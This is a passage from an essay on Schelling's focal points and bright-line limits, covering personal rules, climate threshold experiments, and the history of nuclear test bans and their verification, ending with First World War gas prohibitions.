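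Sometimes both rivals know of a breach that outsiders don't see. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea from November 1950, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials found out and kept it secret. The political scientist Austin Carson argues that both governments preferred secrecy because public knowledge would have created pressure to escalate. The United States did something similar in Indochina. Schelling described its aid as limited to "material, not people", but pilots employed by a CIA-owned airline flew supplies to the French at Dien Bien Phu, and two of them died when their plane was shot down in May 1954.

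These cases complicate the idea that publicity protects a line. A hidden breach lets a government avoid blame, but it also lets the other side hold back without looking weak, so the public version of the limit can survive. Third parties may also see a breach and do nothing, as most governments did after India's test.

### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander adapted Schelling's idea to slippery slopes in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). In his example, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone then offers him the same sum to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. That seems harmless, and he could give the money to charity.

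Suppose that Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous than he currently is, but no more. He plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop at 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 per cent and is comfortable with falling to 90. At 90, he will be comfortable with 85. If nothing stops him, he takes a hundred pills, earns $100 million and kills people.

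Refusing even the first pill would avoid this but give up $5 million that he could have had safely. Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", a point that Gandhi commits in advance to defend. He could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted his oath, he could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

Gandhi's limit of 95 per cent holds mainly because of the friend. Nothing makes 95 per cent stand out from 94 or 96 before Gandhi commits himself, and afterwards he stops because he would otherwise lose his possessions. The only naturally salient point on the scale is no pills at all. So the example shows that an arbitrary number can hold if someone attaches a penalty to it, which is rather different from Schelling's argument.

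Alexander's other example is closer to it. He is playing a computer game and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth losing ten minutes of sleep, and they still do at 12:10. But if midnight is the only believable stopping point, the alternative to stopping then is probably to play all night. Midnight is a number, and it is useful because 12:10 is a much less convincing place to stop.

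### Why "no drinks" is easier than "two drinks"

The psychiatrist George Ainslie had already developed a theory of such rules, most accessibly in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). The theory starts from evidence that people and animals discount rewards steeply over short delays and more gently as the delay grows. A common formula divides the value of a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay.

Suppose a drink is worth 6 to a man on the evening he has it, and a clear head is worth 10 a day later. He divides each value by one plus the delay in days. Five days beforehand, the drink is worth 6/6, or 1, and the clear head is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so he intends to stay sober. On the evening itself, the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 10/2, or 5, so he drinks. If he discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay, his preference would never reverse.

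Ainslie's remedy is a personal rule, which makes tonight's choice a precedent for later ones. If the man expects to repeat tonight's choice on the next nine evenings, he has to compare ten evenings of one choice with ten evenings of the other.

| What he thinks he is choosing | Value of drinking | Value of abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tonight only | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Tonight and the next nine evenings | 17.6 | 20.2 |

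The rewards haven't changed, but abstaining now wins, provided he believes that tonight counts as a precedent. Under a rule of two drinks, he can tell himself that the third glass was small, that he started late, or that the first was really a beer. Each excuse makes tonight an exception, which puts him back in the top row of the table. He also decides on the third drink after having had two, so he is in something like Gandhi's position. A rule of no drinks offers fewer excuses. Ainslie noted that dieters have a harder time than drinkers because they can't give up food altogether, so they have no comparably clear line.

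There is some experimental support for the idea of precedent. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello reported in 2001 that students were more willing to wait for larger rewards when they considered a series of similar choices together. This supports the claim about adding up rewards across a series, but it doesn't show that a categorical rule is better than a numerical one. Even "no drinks" leaves room for excuses, such as New Year's Eve. Ainslie also warned that rules can magnify lapses, because a person who breaks one may lose faith in his ability to keep it and give up trying. Schelling had the same worry about the first use of a nuclear weapon.

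### Where one person differs from two states

Ainslie took the comparison with limited war from Schelling, and it holds in part. A person who drinks tonight has interests that partly conflict with his own interests tomorrow, and he cannot sign a contract with his later self. But he also cannot retaliate against his earlier self. The only penalty for a lapse is that he loses confidence in his later choices. A state can answer a breach with sanctions or force, so lines between states could be stronger.

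In other respects, limits between states are weaker than personal rules. A man usually knows whether he has had a drink, even if he makes excuses for it, but a state may not know whether its rival has built a bomb. The man's successive selves also share a body and most of their aims, whereas a state may gain from a breach precisely because its rival loses, and may not mind if the limit collapses afterwards. And nobody holds the great powers' most valuable possessions as security for their promises, as Gandhi's friend does for his.

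The pills are also a poor model of an aggressor using salami tactics, who wants everything from the start, but they fit the defender better. A public that has tolerated five small breaches may find the sixth less shocking, and its government may then lower its standards.

Alexander also imagines a country where 49 per cent of people are atheists hostile to religion and 51 small religions each have 1 per cent. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists, Sikhs and Jains lets the government ban all three. The remaining religions then have 48 per cent against the atheists' 49, and can no longer protect themselves. They would have done better to defend every religion, including the ones they disliked. States face the same temptation to let a breach pass when its victim is unpopular.

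He admits that one exception doesn't always lead to others. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban other unpopular opinions, so an exception can become a new fence if tradition protects it. This qualifies Schelling's argument, because a line with one well-understood exception may be stable once people are used to it, even if nobody could have found it by guessing.

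### When a number marks a real danger

The best experimental evidence that a plain number can coordinate behaviour comes from research on climate change. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which groups had to avoid a shared disaster. In it, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game.

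Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15, which came partly out of a separate fund of €20. With a threshold of 150, if ten players bought 15 chips each, they would each go home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, they would each get €16.

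Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. In one version they knew the threshold was exactly 150. In the others they knew only a range centred on 150, and a computer picked the threshold at random after they had contributed.

The researchers predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than about 16 chips. Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of the range, where it would be completely safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses the 5 cents it would have paid him, so he gains 95 cents. But if the range is *w* chips wide, he also adds 1/*w* to the probability of losing €15. Holding back pays when

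0.95 > 15/*w*

which means when *w* is more than about 15.8. For a range of 145 to 155, one missing chip costs him €1.50 on average, so he should contribute. For 140 to 160 it costs him 75 cents, so he should not.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
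| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the three wider versions, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance of escaping, and the other had a 7 per cent chance. Earlier research had found that uncertainty about the disaster's severity made no such difference, so the students specifically needed to know where the danger began.

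Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether late information could help a group that began uncertain about the threshold. Their 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each participant had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 a round. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

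Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of them received a warning that narrowed the range. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers counted how many had contributed at least $120.

| What the group knew | Groups that reached $120 |
| --- | --- |
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| $84 to $156 after five rounds | 40% |
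| $108 to $132 after five rounds | 70% |

With ten groups in each row, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups that received it reached $132 ($22 a person), the total that guaranteed safety.

These results count against any claim that only categories can coordinate behaviour, because 150 chips and $120 do not differ in kind from nearby amounts. A number can coordinate behaviour if everyone knows what it is and crossing it is disastrous. Both amounts also divided into convenient equal shares, 15 chips a player and $2 a round, which may have helped.

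Few limits on weapons meet the second condition. Barrett wrote in an earlier theoretical paper that when a catastrophic threshold is known, "nature herself enforces an agreement". But a state that tests a bomb of 151 kilotons instead of 150 faces no automatic penalty. Other governments have to penalize it, and doubt about when they would act has much the same effect as doubt about where the threshold lies. The laboratory penalty also fell on everyone, including players who had held back, whereas a state that exceeds an arms limit may gain while its rivals lose. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when the threshold is uncertain, countries need a deliberate means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

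### What bright lines cost

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice, between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 60 miles an hour" is a rule, because the lawmaker decides what it requires before anyone drives. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides what it required after the accident. Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules usually cost more to write, since somebody has to work out the details in advance, but standards cost more for people deciding how to act and for the courts that later judge them. People are also more likely to do what the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

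A rule is therefore more worth the effort of writing when the same question will come up often. An arms control treaty may govern only a few important decisions by a few governments, which weakens this argument for rules. But a standard needs somebody to apply it, and most arms control agreements have no court that can impose an answer on a great power. If a treaty allowed only "reasonable" nuclear research, each government would judge its own research reasonable. A state also knows its own military needs better than anyone else and can exaggerate them. These are strong reasons for rivals to prefer rules, even when the rules are hard to write.

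Kaplow also separated this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A tax code consists largely of rules, but it is too detailed to be a bright line. Negotiators can add exceptions to make a rule fit its purpose better, but each exception gives the parties something else to interpret. A line that stays bright will therefore be crude, covering some cases it should exclude and missing some it should cover.

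A bright line will forbid some harmless acts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on nuclear explosives covers even a device that a state would have used to dig a canal. A bright line will also permit some harmful acts, such as the firebombing of Tokyo, which involved no nuclear weapons. Defenders of a bright line have to accept such results, because a government that makes an exception whenever the line leads to a bad result is applying a standard instead.

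A bright line also shows a rival exactly how far it can go. Altman and Miller noted that scholars had written almost nothing about the trade-offs between red lines on nuclear programmes, and asked which weaknesses in each would let a state advance while limiting the punishment. As with Obama's red line for Iran, a threat over a finished weapon can seem to permit the work leading up to one. Some of that work may be innocent. Japan has more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored abroad, and the treaty permits this under inspection. That is enough for about 5,000 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's usual measure of 8 kilograms each. Few governments think Japan is planning to build bombs, but a state that was planning to could stockpile plutonium under the same rules.

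Negotiators can reduce this problem by drawing the line early enough that a state just short of it is still far from having a weapon. A ban on enrichment and reprocessing plants would do that, but it would also forbid much ordinary fuel production.

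## The nuclear test ban: from 150 kilotons to zero

Nuclear testing allows an unusually direct comparison between the two kinds of line, because much the same governments limited the same activity first with a number and later with a category. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons. In 1996 most of the world's governments backed a treaty that bans every nuclear explosion. (An even earlier treaty, from 1963, drew its line by place. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests alone.)

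President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. They had failed to agree on limits for strategic weapons and wanted something to show for the summit. The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and far below the largest tests that either country had conducted. It was meant to restrain the development of very powerful warheads, and a limit of 140 or 160 kilotons would have done that about as well.

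The two governments also allowed for accidental breaches, since designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Soviet negotiators pointed out that a device with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might turn out to be more powerful. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* puts the resulting allowance at one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit a year.

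### Measuring an explosion from another continent

Until 1988 neither country could put instruments at the other's test site during a test, so each estimated yields from the shaking that reached distant seismometers. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes the steps. An analyst measures the largest ground movement in the first few seconds of the signal, divides it by the time the ground takes to complete one cycle, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The result is the seismic magnitude, *m*. The analyst then works back to the yield in kilotons, *Y*, from a relation of the form

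*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + *c*

where *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield, and *c* corrects for the geology of the test site.

Because magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, large differences in yield produce small differences in magnitude. One published formula, for one type of wave and the rocks at the American test site in Nevada, gives a magnitude of about 6.00 for the legal limit of 150 kilotons and 6.22 for twice that, a difference of only 0.22. Single readings of the P wave, the first wave to arrive, typically had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4. Correcting for the peculiarities of each station reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.15, and analysts could reduce it further by averaging many stations.

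Seismologists express the remaining error as a factor. A factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the best estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

| Method | Error factor | Range of true yields if the best estimate is 150 kt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual American practice for Soviet tests in the 1980s | 2 | 75 to 300 kt |
| Several types of seismic wave combined | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kt |
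| Seismic estimates at the well-studied Nevada site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kt |

Combining three independent methods, each with an error factor of 2, gives a factor of 2 raised to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5.

Random error is hard to exploit, even when the range is as wide as 75 to 300 kilotons. With an error factor of 2, a 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of measuring 150 or less, and five such tests have about one chance in 2,500 of all doing so. A government that wanted a series of tests above the limit would have to expect a conspicuous result sooner or later.

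### Charges of Soviet cheating

Without a correction for geology, American analysts also consistently overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. They had calibrated their formula for the Nevada test site, which lies in a geologically young region where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the energy well, so the same bomb would shake distant stations harder if it went off there. By the published relation above, a geological difference worth 0.22 magnitude units would make every 150-kiloton test look like a 300-kiloton one.

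President Carter's administration introduced a correction in 1977, which critics saw as a way to avoid confronting the Soviet Union. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that a change of assumptions had legalized tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons. The suspicion was understandable, since the new assumptions were convenient. President Reagan's administration later told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

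Seismologists mostly disagreed. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 could have best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts used the same methods. This would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly above it. One group of seismologists found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had almost identical yields, close to 150 kilotons, which would be hard to explain if the Soviet government was ignoring the limit.

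The argument lasted because nobody outside the Soviet Union had an independent measurement to settle it. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the US Senate would not approve the treaty, partly because senators doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. In August and September 1988 the two countries held joint experiments, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, in which each could measure the other's explosion at the test site.

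The American team used a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. As the shock wave moved outwards, it crushed the cable and shortened the electrical circuit. Instruments at the surface recorded how fast the circuit shortened, and the team could calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The method had an error factor of about 1.3 and didn't depend on what lay between Kazakhstan and a distant seismometer, so the team could use it to check the seismic formula as well as the individual test.

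New rules signed in June 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at any test above 50 kilotons and to inspect the site of any test above 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with leading to ratification that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test by then.

### Whether the number held

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) gives the best official assessment. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or "a few slight violations", and could not see what military purpose a slight violation would have served. The limit therefore held, or very nearly held, for a decade and a half, although the treaty was unratified for most of that time.

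This counts against the view that a limit at a point on a continuous scale invites one small step after another. The limit may have held partly because such steps would not have added up. A test of 160 kilotons brings a state hardly any closer to a test of 170, whereas each kilogram of enriched uranium brings it closer to a bomb. The limit was also fairly easy to keep, since both countries could meet most of their needs with smaller explosions and went on developing new warheads under it. A limit of 5 kilotons would have required much more restraint from both governments.

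The main weakness of the 150-kiloton limit was that blame for a violation was hard to establish. Both sides agreed on what the number meant, but for years American officials couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union had exceeded it.

### Bargaining over the smallest test

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended testing in October 1991. France followed in April 1992, and that autumn Congress forced President Bush to halt US tests. Negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree. Johnson (2009) gives a detailed account in *Unfinished Business*, based partly on her reporting from Geneva at the time.

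The five recognised nuclear powers discussed among themselves which activities the ban should still allow. Much of the argument was about hydronuclear experiments, in which engineers set off the chemical explosives in a modified warhead that contains too little plutonium or uranium for a full nuclear explosion. A chain reaction begins but dies out almost at once, and may release less energy than the chemical explosives do. The engineers learn how the metal behaves under pressure and whether the weapon is safe in an accident.

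The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from the disarmament group that Johnson directed, gives each government's preferred limit.

| Government | Largest nuclear yield it wanted to allow | Multiple of the American figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1 |
| Britain | 40–50 kg | 22–28 |
| Russia | 10 tons | About 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tons | About 56,000–167,000 |
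| China | None, officially | – |

The American figure, four pounds, came from a safety standard. It was the maximum nuclear yield allowed if a weapon's chemical explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a plane crash. The number made sense to American engineers but meant little to anyone else. American officials defined it as "zero", which China refused to accept.

China's position was less strict than it appeared. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), if there had to be a yield limit, China reportedly preferred one in the hundreds of tons. It also wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

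No yield limit suited all five nuclear powers because the value of a small test depended on who conducted it. Other governments believed that American scientists could learn much about weapon design from experiments with yields of 1.8 kilograms, while countries with less advanced technology needed larger ones. A low limit would therefore have favoured the United States, but a high one would have allowed real weapons development. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental group, calculated that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new designs for the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon.

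Monitoring could not provide a reason to settle on one figure either. Seismometers could not reliably distinguish yields of 1.8 kilograms, 50 kilograms and 10 tons, and preparations for a hydronuclear experiment at a test site could look much like preparations for a larger test. In 1994 negotiators argued for permitting the experiments because nobody could verify a ban on them. From January 1995 opponents cited the same difficulty to argue that permitted experiments would help conceal forbidden ones.

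### How zero won

In March 1995 Australia proposed a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The wording came almost directly from the 1963 treaty and set no yield limit. It quickly became the favourite, but it did not yet settle what counted as an explosion. The nuclear powers could still hope to agree privately that a small enough release of energy was not one.

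In May the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. As part of the bargain, the nuclear powers promised a test ban by 1996 and "utmost restraint" in the meantime. China tested a bomb four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more French tests, and the Pentagon pressed for an American limit of 500 tons. Non-aligned governments in Geneva, many of which felt cheated, issued a statement rejecting any threshold.

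On 10 August France endorsed the Australian wording and said it wanted a truly comprehensive ban. The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban". Britain followed in September. Russia did not follow until the next spring, when its ambassador surprised his colleagues by saying that Russia had always opposed thresholds. By then China had also accepted the wording, and it later gave up its proposed exemption for peaceful explosions in return for a chance to raise the subject again at a future review.

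Schelling's theory fits the outcome well. Five governments had spent more than a year discussing limits that differed by a factor of over 100,000, without agreeing on any of them. Zero was the only limit that didn't require them to favour one country's laboratory over another's. It was also familiar, because governments had talked about ending all tests since 1954. According to the Acronym Institute, Clinton in practice had to choose between a real zero and a much higher limit, because the other nuclear powers wouldn't accept the American figure.

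Zero had been an option since the first day of the talks, but that alone did not make it prevail. In 1994 some governments without nuclear weapons were prepared to overlook very small hydronuclear tests if the five nuclear powers could agree among themselves. Johnson thinks the nuclear powers lost whatever chance they had of getting a low threshold accepted because they took too long to agree. If they had settled on a figure that summer, the treaty might well have included it or rested on a private understanding about it.

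Several other factors explain the timing better. The French position depended on domestic politics, and France stalled until its presidential election in May 1995. Chirac's final series of tests was supposed to give French scientists the data they needed to maintain their weapons by simulation. With those tests planned, France had less need for a threshold that allowed small tests afterwards.

The tests provoked far more anger than the French government expected. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and in July broadcasters showed French commandos storming a Greenpeace ship near the Pacific test site. Chirac reportedly complained that nobody had reminded him of the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. In the United States, campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters in under two months, and 137 members of Congress signed appeals for a zero-yield ban.

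Until May 1995, other states had some leverage over the nuclear powers, which needed their votes to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The extension removed that leverage, and China's test suggested that it had mattered. Other governments were left with a deadline and a written promise that they could accuse the nuclear powers of breaking.

Technical advice made it easier to give up small tests. The US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had commissioned a study from the JASON group, which advises the government on defence science. The study, published on 4 August, concluded that explosions below one kiloton would add only marginally to confidence in the safety of existing weapons. The weapons laboratories were divided on this. Some of their scientists wanted to go on testing, and others had a stake in the well-funded programme of simulation and experiment that was to replace it. Clinton promised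 to keep that programme going, maintain the ability to resume tests, and consider withdrawing from the treaty if he could no longer rely on an important weapon.

Protest and the JASON report explain why Clinton was ready to make a concession in August 1995. They don't fully explain why he went to zero, since a return to 1.8 kilograms would also have meant overruling the Pentagon. The focal-point account helps explain that choice, but it is hard to separate from fairness, because zero was also the only limit that gave no state a legal right to tests that others were not advanced enough to benefit from. France may show how a clear position draws others to it. Its announcement of 10 August may not have ruled out tests of a few kilograms. After Clinton had said "zero" in public, reserving the right to such tests would have looked foolish, and on 16 August France confirmed that it meant zero too.

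### What the treaty bans

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Article I, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing* (2026), uses Australia's wording and bans any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

The omission was deliberate. A definition would have needed either a number, which would have reopened the argument about kilograms, or a technical description, which could easily have covered too much or too little. India tried a technical description in June 1995. Its draft prohibited any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing nuclear material with chemical explosives "or other means". That would have banned laboratory fusion experiments, which India itself wanted to pursue. And because the draft otherwise referred only to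 "test" explosions, critics said it would have allowed peaceful ones. Western delegations mocked the draft and declined India's invitation to improve it.

The nuclear powers instead explained what they meant in public statements. Under the zero-yield standard, a test may not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists may still conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but each generation of splitting atoms is smaller than the last. These experiments release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, so "zero" is not quite literal. Britain's ambassador nevertheless said that the treaty should ban test explosions that release any nuclear energy, "no matter how small".

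A chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't, which gives the line a physical basis that 1.8 kilograms lacked. An engineer beside the experiment can measure the difference, but a foreign government usually can't. When the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments in late 1995, Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised them, and some diplomats worried that countries with advanced laboratories would continue much as before.

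Relying on statements also leaves governments open to the charge that they privately interpret the ban differently, as American officials have suggested Russia does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* responds that the State Department itself says all five powers have publicly affirmed what Article I prohibits.

The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant counted 179 ratifications in September 2026.

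### Below what monitors can identify

Enforcing a limit of zero would require monitors to find even the smallest possible explosion, which no network can do. The difficulty is mostly in identifying what caused a signal. In July 1985 instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. But a small signal might also come from an earthquake, a mine collapse or a quarry blast, which are much more common at low magnitudes.

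A state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In a tight hole, the blast crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and sends a strong pulse into the earth. In a big enough cavity, the pressure spreads over so much wall that the rock only flexes and springs back. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that this can make the signal up to 70 times weaker at low frequencies, but only about 7 to 10 times weaker at high ones. A fully decoupled explosion of around 3 kilotons might register only magnitude 3.0.

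The Office thought that decoupling could not hide explosions above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly dig a large and strong enough cavity. Between about 2 and 10 kilotons, the tester would need a thick salt deposit, in which engineers can hollow out large spaces. Below about 2 kilotons, a cavity in granite would be enough. A tester might also time the explosion to coincide with a large mining blast, but could never be sure that the deception would work or that nobody involved would talk.

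Monitoring has improved a great deal since 1988. When North Korea conducted its first test in 2006, with a yield below one kiloton, more than 20 stations detected it, although the treaty's monitoring network was little more than half built. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, now says the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons and above. That threshold is still nearly 280,000 times the 1.8 kilograms the United States once wanted to permit, and well above the 100 to 200 tons at which Cochran and Paine thought designers could learn something useful.

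The Office of Technology Assessment had described a way to avoid this gap. The two countries could begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, build a better network, and lower the limit as their instruments improved. The legal limit would have stayed close to what monitors could check. But governments would have had to negotiate a new number at each stage, and judging by the experience of 1994 and 1995, they would probably have struggled to agree.

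The Office also argued that a complete ban could be worth having even if nobody could verify it down to zero yield, provided that undetected tests would do less harm than the ban did good. On that view, being unable to verify the ban near zero is tolerable as long as governments don't come to believe that their rivals are exploiting the gap.

### Accusations and threats

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. When a journalist asked whether Russia had actually conducted tests that violated it, he would say only that Russia had the "capability", according to the Arms Control Association. He also hinted at doubts about China.

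On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was ambiguous. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, so the order might have concerned missiles. Statements from the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. A few days later the energy secretary said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both denied. President Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

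In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a yield-producing nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activities. China rejected the accusation as unfounded.

The CTBTO's stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said both were far below 500 tons. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes his conclusion that the recordings alone could not reliably show what caused the events. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75. An ordinary earthquake or a muffled test of several hundred tons could produce a signal that small. The United States may have other intelligence, but it has not published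 enough for outsiders to judge.

The treaty would let inspectors search a suspected site for evidence such as radioactive gas, but only once it is in force. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve its instruments. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) reported in October that American scientists had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a muffled nuclear test looks like from a distance.

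By early December 2026 no state was known to have resumed explosive testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who was still warning at the end of August that a resumption "must never become reality". *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) dates the last Chinese test to 1996, the Indian and Pakistani tests to 1998 and the latest North Korean test to 2017. The last American test was in 1992 and the last French one in January 1996. Only North Korea has openly set off a nuclear explosion this century.

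This is a strong record for a treaty that never took legal effect, and banning every explosion, whatever its size, probably helped. Nobody has announced a test of 50 tons and argued that it was too small to matter. Governments accused of small tests deny them, which suggests that they expect others to treat any explosion as a breach. Cost and need also matter. The older nuclear powers have data from hundreds of past tests and can maintain their weapons without more, so they have had less reason to test than a newcomer would.

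The case for bright lines assumes that outsiders can see a breach, and that assumption fails here. Choosing zero ended the dispute about how large a test could be, but it left a dispute about whether a very small test had happened at all. The second dispute may be more dangerous. An American official who believed in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had tested at 170 kilotons had little to gain by demanding an American test of the same size. An official who believes today that China is testing at a few hundred tons can argue that the United States alone is observing the ban, and the phrase "on an equal basis" is close to that argument. An open American test in response would end the public limit, which a secret test would leave intact.

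Raising the legal limit to 500 tons would not obviously help. The same suspicions would arise about muffled tests of 600 tons or a kiloton, and states would gain the right to conduct tests useful for designing weapons. Better access would help more. The Arms Control Association proposed in 2019 that American and Russian experts visit each other's test sites, which is roughly how the two countries settled their quarrel over 150 kilotons. In 1988, however, both governments were openly testing, so there was an explosion to measure. China would now have to let foreigners into a secret site to show that no test had taken place.

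## Categories that failed and numbers that held

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lasted even though it was arbitrary. Other cases also fit Schelling's thesis poorly. Armies have broken limits on particular kinds of weapons or targets, while some limits on tonnage or warhead numbers have held fairly well.

### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The promise did not cover gas delivered by other means, or shells that also had another purpose. It also stopped binding anyone once a state outside the declaration joined the war.

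Germany used the gaps almost at once. In October 1914 its artillery fired shrapnel shells that also held an irritant powder. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Germany claimed this was legal because the gas came from cylinders (Morrow 2009, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*). Britain replied with its own cylinders that September. Later both sides fired gas shells, which plainly broke the declaration.

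The declaration was categorical, but it banned only one way of delivering gas. Gas from a cylinder did the same harm as gas from a shell, so the declaration left a tempting alternative that it did not cover. Schelling's argument supports a limit of "no gas", which is different from and much stronger than "no gas shells".

The loophole was probably not the main cause, though. The 1899 conference had also forbidden "poison or poisoned weapons", a very broad category, and that rule did not stop Germany either. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nobody knew before the war how useful gas would be, and that Germany wanted a weapon that would win it. Once both armies had gas, the wording of the rules made little difference.

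### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

Britain and Germany began the next war with limits on submarines, bombing and gas, and the three fared very differently.

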